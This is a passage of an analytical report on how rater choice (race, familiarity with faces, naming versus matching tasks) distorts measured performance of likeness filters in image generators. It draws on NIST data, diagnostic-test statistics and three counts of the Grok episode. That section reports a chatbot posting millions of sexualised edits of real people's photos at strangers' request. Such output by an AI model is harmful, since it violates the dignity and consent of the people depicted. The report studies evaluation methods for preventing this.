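In practice, the effect of raters' race is hard to separate from the effect of their familiarity with the people pictured. A panel hired in Poland will be mostly White and will also know more Polish actors than Nigerian ones. If it labels pictures of the Nigerian actors badly, the reason may be that the raters have never seen those actors before, and Polish raters of Nigerian descent might do no better.

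The other-race effect can still cause harm because a weakness shared by most of the panel doesn't cancel out in a large panel the way differences between individuals partly do.

### How a panel can create a gap or hide one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter works equally well for two groups of celebrities, A and B. For each group, 110 pictures get past the filter, of which 10 show the requested celebrity and 100 show somebody else. Nine of the ten raters belong to group A and one to group B, and each rater judges an equal share of each group's pictures. Every rater recognises 90% of the true likenesses, but raters wrongly accept 5% of the other pictures when the faces are from their own group and 15% when they aren't.

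The panel's false-alarm rate is then (9 × 5% + 1 × 15%) / 10 = 6% for pictures of group A and (9 × 15% + 1 × 5%) / 10 = 14% for pictures of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that really show the celebrity | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, accepted by the panel | 9 | 9 |
| Other pictures, wrongly accepted | 6 | 14 |
| Filter failures the panel reports | 15 | 23 |

The evaluator would report that the filter fails about 50% more often for group B, even though it fails equally often for both groups. With nine raters from group B and one from group A, the same pictures would produce the opposite result, 23 failures for A and 15 for B. With five raters from each group, the evaluator would count 19 failures for each group, which removes the gap but is still nearly twice the true number.

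Missed likenesses can instead hide a real gap. Suppose the filter is worse for group B, so that of 200 pictures per group, 100 show the celebrity for group A and 125 for group B. The same panel now makes no false alarms, but its members recognise 90% of the likenesses from their own group and 70% of those from the other. Overall, the panel recognises 88% of the likenesses for A and 72% for B, so it reports 88 failures for A and 90 for B. The filter looks fair, although it lets through 25% more likenesses of group B.

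Real raters make both kinds of error, and which one dominates depends on how many of the pictures are true likenesses. Based on the percentages for Asian faces in Wang and colleagues' matching test, if 10 of 100 pictures showed the right person, White raters would report about 39 matches and Asian raters about 29. If 90 did, White raters would report 56 and Asian raters 64. The two groups would report the same number at about 55 true likenesses. A mostly White panel would therefore tend to make a good filter, which lets few likenesses through, look worse for Asian celebrities and a bad filter look better. The distortion would be smaller with easier pairs than the difficult ones in this test.

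Agreement among the raters won't reveal the problem, because raters who share a weakness aren't independent checks on one another. Meissner and Brigham open their article with the case of five Black men whom a Florida grand jury wrongfully indicted for a murder in 1971. Five White eyewitnesses had identified them, and the prosecution presented the number of witnesses as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Investigators for the defence later found the real perpetrators, who were convicted on fingerprint evidence. Nobody can say how much of the witnesses' error was due to race.

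A more useful check is to have a second panel, drawn mostly from the other group, label the same pictures. If the gap between groups of celebrities shrinks or reverses with the second panel, at least part of it comes from the raters. If it stays the same, the filter or the image generator is a more likely cause.

### Does software make the same errors?

Face-recognition software also makes more errors with some groups than with others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures how often each algorithm it tests wrongly matches photographs of two different people. According to *NIST's FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets one threshold per algorithm so that the overall false-match rate is 3 in 100,000, then compares groups at that threshold.

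*Face Recognition*, a June presentation (Grother, 2026), gives results for one algorithm and men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 pairs born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, so the rate for Ghana was about 15 times the rate for Poland. It hardly ever matched a man born in Ghana with one born in Poland. But errors within a group matter more to an evaluator, because an image model that fails to draw a Ghanaian actor will probably draw some other West African man.

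The gaps can be much wider when software searches a whole database, as an auditor might do to identify a woman in a picture found online. Their size depends heavily on the algorithm. *NIST's Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, cites one result in which searches for East Asian women produced about 200 times as many false positives as searches for European women, another in which the rate for West African women was 19 times the European rate, and others in which no group exceeded three times that rate.

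NIST warns that these search results partly reflect who is in the database, because a larger group offers more chances for a false match. The test database contained about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 eastern European women. That difference might explain a threefold or fourfold gap, but not a 200-fold one. West African women were the smallest group, with fewer than 11,000, so for them the imbalance should have made the gap smaller.

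Software errors vary with sex and age too. In another NIST presentation, one algorithm produced 1 false positive per 1,000 searches for men aged 30 to 45 and, at the same threshold, nearly 9 per 1,000 for women of that age.

Face recognition algorithms make false matches even with excellent photographs. One possible cause, according to NIST, is that the training data contain too few faces from a group, which seems similar to human raters' lack of experience with a group. Missed matches depend more on the photography, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin. An evaluator can reduce these errors by checking that the reference photos are equally good for every group.

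These error rates are much lower than people's error rates in matching tests, but the tests aren't comparable. NIST mostly compares good portraits of people who don't necessarily look alike, whereas psychologists choose difficult pairs. An evaluator who wants software to accept an imperfect generated likeness may also have to lower its match threshold, which makes false matches more common in every demographic group.

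In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) used identity scores to estimate how many training images a model needs before it can imitate a person. They began with Facenet, an older face-recognition model, but it had trouble distinguishing between people from certain demographic groups, so the imitation scores differed drastically between groups. If software rates all the Black women in a test as similar to one another, a generic picture of a Black woman will score high for resembling whichever one the user named, and the image generator will seem to have learned her face.

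Verma and colleagues then compared eight face-recognition models on 60 celebrities, ten in each of six groups defined by skin tone and perceived gender. For each model, they calculated the average similarity between different people in the same group. Four of the models, including Facenet, showed large differences between groups. The researchers chose InsightFace, which showed small ones. Because they used only ten celebrities per group and did not count false matches, the comparison is better for spotting an unfair model than for proving that a model is fair.

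Whether raters and an algorithm make more errors with the same groups depends on who the raters are, because the algorithm has the same weak groups wherever someone runs it. A panel of White Europeans and the algorithm in Grother's presentation would probably both accept too many false matches for Ghanaian and Vietnamese actors. If an evaluator used that panel to check the software, the two would make many of the same mistakes, and their agreement would look like evidence that the scores were right. A panel hired in Ghana would be more likely to disagree with the software about the Ghanaian actors, and that disagreement would be more informative than the European panel's agreement.

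## How does the choice of raters change a filter's measured performance?

When an evaluator scores a likeness filter against raters' labels, the raters' mistakes distort the filter's score. If a rater wrongly sees the actor in a picture that the filter let through, the evaluator records a failure that never happened. If a rater doesn't recognise him in a picture that the filter should have blocked, the evaluator misses a real failure. Medical researchers call this the problem of an imperfect reference standard. They often have to judge a new test for a disease against an older one that also makes mistakes, and their mathematics applies to likeness filters with hardly any changes.

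### From true to measured performance

Suppose a tester requests pictures of many public figures with the safeguards switched off, so that she can see the pictures the filter would block as well as those it would pass. She has settled on a definition of likeness, so each picture either shows the requested person or doesn't. Five numbers describe the test:

- p is the share of pictures that really show the requested person.
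- a is the filter's sensitivity, and b is its specificity.
- s is the raters' sensitivity, and t is their specificity.

Raters say "that's the person" about a share s of the true depictions and, by mistake, about a share 1 − t of the rest. In total they say it about p·s + (1 − p)(1 − t) of the pictures. The filter blocks a share a of the true depictions and 1 − b of the others. If the raters' errors have nothing to do with the filter's errors, the shares multiply:

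measured sensitivity = [p·a·s + (1 − p)(1 − b)(1 − t)] / [p·s + (1 − p)(1 − t)]

The leak rate is the share of all pictures that get past the filter and show the requested person. Its true value is p(1 − a), but the evaluator sees

measured leak rate = p(1 − a)s + (1 − p)·b·(1 − t)

The last term contains harmless pictures that the filter correctly passed and the raters wrongly called a real person.

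Suppose a good filter, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, screens 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 show the requested person. It blocks 950 of those 1,000 and passes 50, so the true leak rate is 0.5%. It also passes 8,820 of the other 9,000 pictures. Three panels label the same pictures. The first consists of strangers who compare each picture with a reference photo, the second of people who know the faces, and the third of raters who were hired without regard to whom they know and have to name each face from memory.

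| | Truth | Strangers with a photo | Viewers who know the faces | Unselected raters naming faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' sensitivity and specificity | | 80%, 90% | 97%, 99% | 30%, 99.9% |
| Blocked pictures called the requested person | 950 | 778 | 923 | 285 |
| Passed pictures called the requested person | 50 | 922 | 137 | 24 |
| Filter's measured sensitivity | 95% | 46% | 87% | 92% |
| Measured leak rate | 0.5% | 9.2% | 1.4% | 0.24% |

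The highest measured leak rate is nearly 40 times the lowest, although the filter and the pictures are the same.

### How realistic are these raters?

The raters' error rates in the table are assumptions. For strangers, the assumed sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% are roughly in line with the Sydney passport tests, where sensitivity ranged from 71% to 94% and specificity from 86% to 89%. The assumed specificity is slightly high for lookalikes, but raters would do better with faces that obviously belong to someone else.

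The figures for viewers who know the faces are more optimistic. At the rates that Fysh and colleagues measured for avatars of familiar people (98.6% and 90.8%), the filter's measured sensitivity falls to 53% and the leak rate rises to 8.6%, almost as bad as with strangers. The 90.8% may understate these viewers' accuracy, because the researchers counted a mismatched pair as familiar if the participant knew either person in it. In *The effect of face masks and sunglasses on identity and expression recognition*, ordinary viewers judged pairs of celebrity faces correctly about 89% of the time, while super-recognisers, who score far above average on face tests, were correct about 97% of the time. Masks or sunglasses covered some of the faces, and the ordinary viewers knew only nine of the 12 celebrities on average. An evaluator who assumes a specificity of 99% would therefore have to demonstrate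 it for the particular panel.

For the naming task, sensitivity depends mostly on who is on the list. Students tested by Jenkins and colleagues recognised 23% of 3,441 public figures, while participants in *Informed Consent In Facial Photograph Publishing* recognised the celebrity in 290 of 320 viewings once nothing covered the face. A sensitivity of 30% would suit a list with a few stars and many minor politicians. The specificity of 99.9% is a guess. It is high because a rater can make a false alarm only by producing exactly the requested name, and it would be lower if raters had seen the list of names.

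A naming task also misses some recognition. Carlaw, Huebert and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting a familiar person behind the surgical mask*, describe earlier research in which famous faces that people couldn't identify still seemed more familiar than unknown faces. The evaluator records a miss when a rater thinks "I know him from somewhere" but can't name the actor, even though the rater has recognised him in a sense that might matter to his reputation.

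### When true cases are rare, false alarms take over

When strangers are the raters, the filter appears much worse than it is, because true depictions are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real leaks. The filter passes 8,820 harmless pictures, and at a false-alarm rate of 10% the strangers report 882 of them as leaks. Real leaks add only 40 reports. With these raters, a perfect filter, which blocked every true depiction and nothing else, would have a measured leak rate of 9.0%, and one that leaked twice as much as the filter in the example would have 9.6%. In a test with 1,000 pictures, chance would typically move the result by about 0.9 percentage points, so the evaluator could not tell the three filters apart.

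The formula for measured sensitivity can also be read as a weighted average. When the strangers say "that's the person", they are right 47% of the time (800 of 1,700 pictures). The measured sensitivity is therefore 47% of the filter's true sensitivity plus 53% of its false-alarm rate:

0.47 × 95% + 0.53 × 2% ≈ 46%

More than half of the pictures that the filter supposedly should have blocked are pictures it was right to pass.

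Sensitivity doesn't normally depend on how common true cases are, which is one reason evaluators like to report it, but it does when the reference standard is imperfect. With the same filter and the same strangers as raters, measured sensitivity would be 9% if one picture in a hundred showed the requested person, and 85% if half of them did. A developer who trained the generator to draw fewer real people could therefore sharply lower the filter's measured sensitivity without changing the filter. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023) shows that other common measures have the same weakness. For a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the Matthews correlation coefficient, a popular single-number summary of performance, was close to zero when the reference contained errors and true cases were very rare or very common. The article warns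 that people might discard an adequate classifier because of this.

Published unsafe rates, such as the overall rates of 1.09% to 1.64% in OpenAI's latest image system card, are often about as small as the leak rates in this example. OpenAI's labels came from an automated grader. But if someone used human raters to confirm a 1% leak rate for real people, the raters could wrongly accept only about 0.1% of harmless pictures before their false alarms added more than 0.1 percentage points to the measured rate. In matching experiments, strangers wrongly accept roughly 10% to 25% of lookalikes.

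### Why a naming task makes a system look safer

The raters who name faces from memory measure a leak rate of 0.24%, about half the true figure. They recognise only 15 of the 50 real leaks, and their false alarms add about nine to the count. If they recognised 10% of the people on the list instead of 30%, the measured leak rate would fall to about 0.14%, and the system would look even safer.

The filter's measured sensitivity, however, is nearly right at 92%, because s and p cancel out of the formula when t is 100%, leaving only a. Raters who never make false alarms pick out a small sample of the true depictions, and that sample is representative if their errors are independent of the filter's. An evaluator with such a panel can therefore report how well the filter catches depictions of real people, but not how many get through.

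A naming task also makes the filter look overcautious. These raters fail to recognise 665 of the 950 true depictions that the filter blocks, so the evaluator counts those 665 as harmless pictures wrongly blocked. The filter then appears to block 8.7% of harmless pictures, when the true figure is 2%. A product team that saw the 8.7% figure might loosen the filter.

### When raters and filter miss the same faces

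So far we have assumed that the raters' errors are independent of the filter's. This is unlikely for faces, because raters do better with famous people, and so do filters that rely on a model's knowledge of celebrities.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example of how much correlated errors can inflate a test's measured sensitivity. A new test detects 80% of true typhoid cases, and the older test used as the reference detects 50% and never gives a false positive. Of 100 patients with typhoid, the reference finds 50. If the tests' errors are independent, the new test catches 40 of those 50, and its measured sensitivity is 80%, the correct figure. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with typhoid, the new test catches 48 of the 50, and its measured sensitivity is 96%. It still misses 20 of the 100 patients, but the reference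 also missed 18 of them.

In the filter example's worst case, the filter blocks every true depiction the naming panel can recognise, and the 50 that get through all show people the panel doesn't know. The measured leak rate is then about 0.09%, all of it from false alarms.

Raters and filters can also make the same false alarms. Suppose the filter uses face-recognition software, and the 180 harmless pictures it wrongly blocks show close lookalikes. Raters who know the person only from a reference photo would mistake them for that person too. The evaluator then counts the 180 mistakes as correct blocks, and the measured sensitivity rises from 46% to 55%.

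### How two filters can change places

Raters' errors can favour one filter over another when they correlate with that filter's errors, so even the ranking of filters may be unreliable. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 true depictions, 500 of stars and 500 of little-known people. A fame-based filter blocks 99% of the pictures of stars and 70% of those of little-known people. A gallery filter, which compares each face with stored photos of everyone on a protected list, blocks 90% of both. The raters can name 80% of the stars and 4% of the little-known people, and never give a wrong name.

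| | Fame-based filter | Gallery filter |
|---|---|---|
| Stars passed | 5 | 50 |
| Little-known people passed | 150 | 50 |
| True sensitivity | 84.5% | 90% |
| Leaks the raters report | 10 | 42 |
| Measured sensitivity | 97.6% | 90% |

The gallery filter is better, but the raters report about four times as many leaks from it as from the fame-based filter. Nobody designed the fame-based filter to suit the raters, and within each group of people their errors are independent of the filter's. The errors correlate only because the evaluator pooled easy and difficult faces. Reporting results separately for stars and little-known people would expose most of the problem, although a panel that recognises only 4% of a group will need a great many pictures to estimate its leak rate.

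*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations that fit this example. In realistic medical settings, an imperfect reference usually distorted the difference between two tests only a little. The difference was strongly biased when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not.

Strangers can rank likeness filters wrongly even when their errors are independent, because true depictions may be rare and strangers raise so many false alarms. Suppose a cruder filter than the one in the first example blocks only 90% of true depictions and wrongly blocks 20% of everything else. It lets through twice as many true depictions, but only 7,200 harmless pictures instead of 8,820, so the strangers have fewer chances to raise a false alarm. They would report a leak rate of 8.0% for the crude filter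 and 9.2% for the better one. An evaluator relying on this panel would favor the crude filter because it blocks more harmless pictures.

Related systems can rank differently depending on whether people or software judge them. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods for altering photos to hide the identity of the person shown. They tested the methods on three face-recognition models, then showed 22 people originals beside altered versions. One method, TI-DIM, adds a pattern designed to mislead recognition software. It prevented the software from matching 93.5% of the faces to their originals, but people still said "same person" 88.6% of the time. G²Face, which generates a new face, prevented a software match only 1.0% of the time, while people said "same person" 61.4% of the time. TI-DIM therefore ranks far above G²Face when judged by software but below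 it when judged by people. Each human percentage comes from only about 44 judgments, but the gap between these two methods is large.

A filter built on similar recognition software would probably pass most pictures altered with TI-DIM, and human raters would report those pictures as leaks. An evaluator who used the same kind of software as the reference standard would report hardly any leaks, because the reference and the filter would make the same mistake.

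Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026), in *MYSTIQUE*, found a similar reversal for face-swapping software. Of the nine methods they compared, InSwapper had the highest identity score, 0.715, above the 0.677 for a real photo of the target. Their own method scored 0.601, but raters asked which result looked more like the target chose it over InSwapper 98% of the time. A higher identity score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method is more likely to produce a recognisable deepfake.

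### Estimating errors without an answer key

An evaluator who knows the raters' sensitivity and specificity can work backwards. If errors are independent, the measured leak rate formula rearranges to

true leak rate = [measured leak rate − (1 − t) × share of pictures passed] / (s + t − 1)

For the strangers, this gives (9.22% − 8.87%) / 0.7 = 0.5%, which is correct. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two established medical corrections that also need the reference's error rates.

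The correction is unreliable when leaks are rare. Suppose the evaluator believes the raters' specificity is 90% when it is really 91%. The strangers will then report a leak rate of 8.3%, and the formula will estimate the true leak rate at about −0.8%. The evaluator is subtracting two large numbers to find a small one, so a slight error in either can be as large as the answer. The GFMT2 showed that a panel's specificity can change by far more than one percentage point with the choice of faces.

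A more ambitious approach is to estimate everybody's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without knowing any true answers. Statisticians call this latent-class analysis, because it treats the truth as a hidden (latent) category to which each picture belongs. Hui and Walter published the classic version in 1980. It needs two tests and two populations in which true cases are not equally common. Here the tests could be the filter and the raters. The populations could be a batch of pictures from a restricted version of the generator, of which 10% show the requested person, and a batch from an unrestricted version, of which 60% do. The evaluator doesn't know those percentages. She sees only these counts:

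| | Restricted generator | Unrestricted generator |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, raters say yes | 778 | 4,568 |
| Blocked, raters say no | 352 | 1,212 |
| Passed, raters say yes | 922 | 632 |
| Passed, raters say no | 7,948 | 3,588 |

Each column's four counts add up to 10,000, so each column gives three independent equations, six in all. There are also six unknowns: the share of true depictions in each batch, and the sensitivity and specificity of the filter and of the strangers who served as raters. The equations are enough to find the unknowns if both the filter and the strangers do better than chance. Solving them recovers the correct values, including a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% for the filter, and 80% and 90% for the strangers.

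The method works here because I made up the counts to satisfy its two assumptions. The first is that the filter and the raters are each equally accurate in both batches. This may fail, since the restricted generator may draw poorer likenesses, and people may judge faces differently when true matches become rare. The second is that the filter and the raters make their errors independently. If the filter instead blocks every true depiction that the raters recognise, with all error rates unchanged, the same calculation puts the filter's sensitivity at slightly over 100%, even though it still misses 5% of true depictions.

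Modellers can allow for correlated errors, but then the test results don't contain enough information to estimate every unknown. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (2024) explains this with three tests, whose results can combine in eight ways and so give seven independent numbers. If errors are independent, the model has exactly seven unknowns, but allowing each pair of tests to be correlated, separately among the sick and the healthy, adds six more. For its cancer example, the review therefore adds assumptions from outside the data, such as a reference standard that never gives false positives.

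With more tests, modellers can allow for some correlation between the tests' errors. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* describes an analysis of five tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, on 623 patient samples. The model that worked best allowed for correlated errors among three of the tests, which used the same kind of chemistry. It estimated that about 10% of patients were infected and that the traditional reference, growing the bacteria in a culture, missed some of the infections. Treating the culture as perfect had made all the other tests look worse than they were.

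An evaluator could likewise combine a filter, face-recognition software and several panels, and allow for correlation between panels from the same country. But the hidden category is only whatever best explains the agreement among these sources. If four panels of strangers accept the same lookalikes and one panel of fans rejects them, a model that assumes independence may classify the lookalikes as the actor and estimate that the fans have poor sensitivity. The evaluator needs some pictures with known answers to check for this error.

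*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* proposes a correction that uses the kappa between experts who interpret the same results. The correction could remove some of the effect of random disagreement, but it would not help with errors that the raters share, because shared errors raise kappa.

### What happens when researchers change the raters

No published study appears to have scored the same likeness filter separately with two groups of raters. The closest evidence comes from research on whether images are harmful.

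For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, divided almost evenly among 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. The raters saw 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts and judged each pair on a scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". Each image received ratings from at least 20 of the 30 combinations. Agreement was low, with a reliability of 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

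To test whether the choice of raters changes the result, the researchers simulated an ordinary safety test with five ratings per image. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and looked for images that one set usually rated unsafe and the other safe. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28, or about 6%, that the remaining raters passed. In each category, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed. These differences are small compared with the overall disagreement, but large compared with an unsafe rate of 1% or 2%.

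Rastogi and colleagues also compared the diverse raters' labels with those of two automated safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, and of raters trained in safety policy. The policy raters called 24% of the images unsafe, LlavaGuard 34% and ShieldGemma 25%. All three missed a large share of the images that the diverse raters considered harmful in the "bias" category, while the policy raters and LlavaGuard did better with violent and sexually explicit images. A classifier's measured miss rate therefore depends on whose labels are treated as correct.

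The researchers chose images that had already divided people, so the results exaggerate how much raters disagree about a typical image. For 366 of the 1,000 images, only the person who submitted the image had called it unsafe, and all five policy raters had called it safe. Judging harm also differs from judging identity, because two raters who disagree about harm could both be right about how a picture affects them. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), for example, raters representing young Latino men scored a picture generated for the words "a person with schizophrenia" as mostly not harmful, while those representing young Latina women scored it as completely harmful. When two raters disagree about whether a picture shows a particular actor, at least one is usually wrong, so the evaluator has more reason to find out which.

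Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) argue in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* that judging a likeness depends on knowing the person. They therefore let only the person depicted, or people who know them, compare the outputs of different image generation systems. The researchers work for Phota Labs, which sells one of those systems. The study had ten volunteers and no comparison group of strangers, so it could not measure how much familiarity changed the systems' ranking.

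In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) collected the data needed to compare raters who recognise a person with raters who don't. They showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers from any country the names and photos of 100 public figures, from the very famous to the obscure. The workers first said whether they recognised the person, then rated from 1 to 5 how closely a generated picture resembled the photo. Each picture received nine ratings. But the researchers report only the combined results, not separate results for the two groups. Splitting the ratings by group would show whether familiarity changes how people judge a generated likeness. Applying a cut-off to each group's ratings would then give two sets of labels for scoring the same filter.

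## How does rater choice change estimates of deepfake harm?

Anyone estimating how much harm deepfakes have done must first determine whether images requested by strangers show real people, whereas someone testing a filter knows what she asked the model to draw. An AI model, a human annotator or the person depicted could judge whether an image shows a real person, and the estimate can change severalfold depending on who does.

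The best-documented case is the Grok episode of December 2025 and January 2026, when X users publicly asked xAI's chatbot to undress people in photos or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December. Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini that day, and Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting then.

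### Three counts of Grok's images

The largest total came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, which drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced in 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised and extrapolated from this to estimate a total of 3,002,712.

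Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January. One AI model identified the images containing women, another classified the images as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection by hand. The journalists concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images for the European non-profit AI Forensics and had a Google Gemini model describe each one. The images dated from 25 December to 1 January, and most of that week was before the surge.

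| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3 million | 1.8 million | None given |
| Identity | Some public figures named, no rate | Some examples described, no rate | Public figures in 6% |

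Sampling error hardly matters here. The Center's 65% comes from 20,000 random images, so its margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images in 3 million. Most of the gap between the two totals comes from what each organisation counted. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images in just 11 days* reports that almost two million of the Center's images showed women, which is about 43% of all the images Grok made in that period. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women, which is also 43% of the whole sample, so the three counts nearly agree for women.

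That agreement is encouraging, but all three organisations used AI models to judge the pictures, and the models may make the same mistakes. It is also unclear how much human checking the Center did. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the Center used an AI tool to classify the sample, while a spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed".

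The Center's definition covered anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", as Engadget quotes it. If a woman asked Grok to improve the sky in her own beach photo, the result would count. The Center didn't look at the original photos or the prompts, so it couldn't tell which images were edits of real photos, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had consented.

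The 3 million is therefore an estimate of how many images showed a photorealistic person in certain clothes or positions. People easily read more into it. For example, in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) say the Center estimated that Grok generated millions of sexualised images "of real people". Most of the images probably did show real people, because so many users asked Grok to alter photos, but the Center's count can't establish that.

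Only Bouchaud measured identity, and only by using the Gemini model to classify whether each image contained a recognisable public figure. The model identified public figures in 6% of the images. Bouchaud concluded that the overwhelming majority probably showed regular users or niche influencers.

### Correcting the 6%

The Gemini model was the rater in a naming task, and it will have missed some public figures and misidentified some other people as public figures. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand for clothing and gender but not identity, so the model's error rates for public figures are unknown.

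Epidemiologists have a standard way to correct a measured share for such errors, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. This Rogan-Gladen correction rests on the same algebra as the correction for leak rates:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In Bouchaud's sample, 6% is about 1,200 images. The table shows how many of them could be mistakes under two pairs of error rates assumed for illustration.

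| Assumed sensitivity and specificity | Images that really show a public figure | Recognised by the model | Other images wrongly marked | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 99% | 1,695 | 1,017 | 183 | 8.5% |
| 90%, 96% | 465 | 419 | 781 | 2.3% |

The true share is nearly four times as high with the first pair as with the second. With the second, about two thirds of the people the model identifies as public figures would be somebody else, even though the model would be correct on 96% of the images that show no public figure.

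The measured share also implies that the model's specificity on this sample must have been at least 94%, because if it had wrongly marked more than 6% of the other images, its total would have been above 6%. At exactly 94%, the correction gives a true share of zero. Zero is too low, because the people the model named most often included Donald Trump, Cristiano Ronaldo and Musk, whom X users would be likely to put in pictures. But the model named more than 350 people, and the names that came up only once or twice are less reliable.

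Some evidence suggests that Gemini models make this kind of mistake. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied AI-made sexual images and videos on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan and needed to separate celebrities from everyone else. A single Gemini model too often mistook ordinary people for celebrities, so they had the model verify each celebrity label before they accepted it. With this second step, the model correctly classified 88 of 100 images that they had labelled by hand, compared with 68 for a classifier trained on a fixed list of celebrities. The researchers used a newer Gemini model than Bouchaud did and a broader definition of celebrity, which included influencers with more than 10,000 followers, so we can't assume the same accuracy for the Grok images.

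Correcting the estimate also requires knowing the direction of the errors, not just the overall accuracy. Cui and colleagues report that 55.8% of the 24,105 items they found depicted non-celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. They don't give the mix of celebrities and non-celebrities in their 100 test images, so suppose it was half and half. If the 12 errors were split evenly between the two groups, the corrected share of non-celebrities would be about 58%, close to the published figure. If all 12 were ordinary people mistaken for celebrities, it would be 73%. If all 12 were celebrities the model missed, it would be 42%, and non-celebrities would no longer be the majority. The verification step makes this last kind of error more likely, because it can remove a celebrity label but not add one.

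Bouchaud's broader conclusion is better supported. If half of the Grok images showed public figures, the model must have missed at least 88% of them. That is implausible for people as famous as Ronaldo, but much less so if "public figure" includes every influencer with 10,000 followers, since a general-purpose model may never have learned to recognise them. So most of the images didn't show world-famous people, but we don't know how many showed private people. Some may not have shown a real person at all, which the inference from 6% doesn't account for.

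### Following a picture back to its source

An auditor can often tell that a picture shows a real person without recognising the face. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95.3% were replies. Of those replies, 97.5% were under somebody else's post, which is about 93% of all the mentions. When such a reply asks for a photo to be edited, the photo is often in the post directly above.

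If a woman has posted a selfie and a stranger's reply tells Grok to change her clothes, the auditor knows that the output was made from a real woman's photo. The auditor doesn't need to recognize her, so her fame and the auditor's skill with faces of her ethnic group make no difference. Knowing that the photo is real is usually enough for counting victims, since the count depends on whether a real person was depicted, not who she is.

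The 95.3% covers every kind of mention, though. Bouchaud's original analysis puts requests for images at a quarter of the mentions or somewhat more and gives no separate reply rate for them, although AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes all 50,000 posts as image requests. Some people also attach a photo to their own request, and some ask for a picture of a person who doesn't exist.

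Fontana and colleagues used such reply chains to audit Grok. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, 51,477 of which contained an image it had generated. They kept the earlier post and its photo together with the user's request and Grok's answer. They then used an open-source AI model to assess, partly by comparing the photo with the output, whether the user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had complied.

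The model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations whose images were still available, or 5.3%. One researcher reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the total. Human review cut the estimate by more than two fifths. The researchers used one reviewer to limit how many people saw disturbing material, so the result depends on that person's judgment. When three researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, their kappa was about 0.73 for both questions. This is good agreement, but another reviewer could still reach a different total.

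The three raters' disagreements show when provenance is not enough to settle a case. Sometimes the source photo was missing. In other cases, the raters had trouble deciding whether an image depicted a real person, or whether the photo and the output showed the same person. Comparing the photo and the output means matching a stranger's face, and this problem remains when Grok has redrawn the person instead of changing only the clothes. But a poor match doesn't matter to an auditor who defines depiction by provenance.

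The wording of a request is also evidence about consent, though the Center could not judge whether consent was given. In 57 of the 1,526 conversations, users wrote as if they were the person in the photo. Excluding these conversations lowers the estimate only to 2.94%. The wording can mislead, since a user can lie about being the person pictured, and someone who writes "her" may have her permission.

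This 3% doesn't show that the Center's 65% was exaggerated, because Fontana and colleagues collected their data after X had introduced its restrictions and counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok images showing people in minimal attire had already fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

Provenance was less helpful for telling private people from public ones. Fontana and colleagues had the AI model assign a role to each targeted person, across 1,822 entries. It classed 25.1% as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals, with the rest divided among politicians, adult content creators and "other". Two human annotators did the same task on 200 entries, and their agreement reached a kappa of only 0.44. After they settled their disagreements, the model's labels matched theirs 52% of the time.

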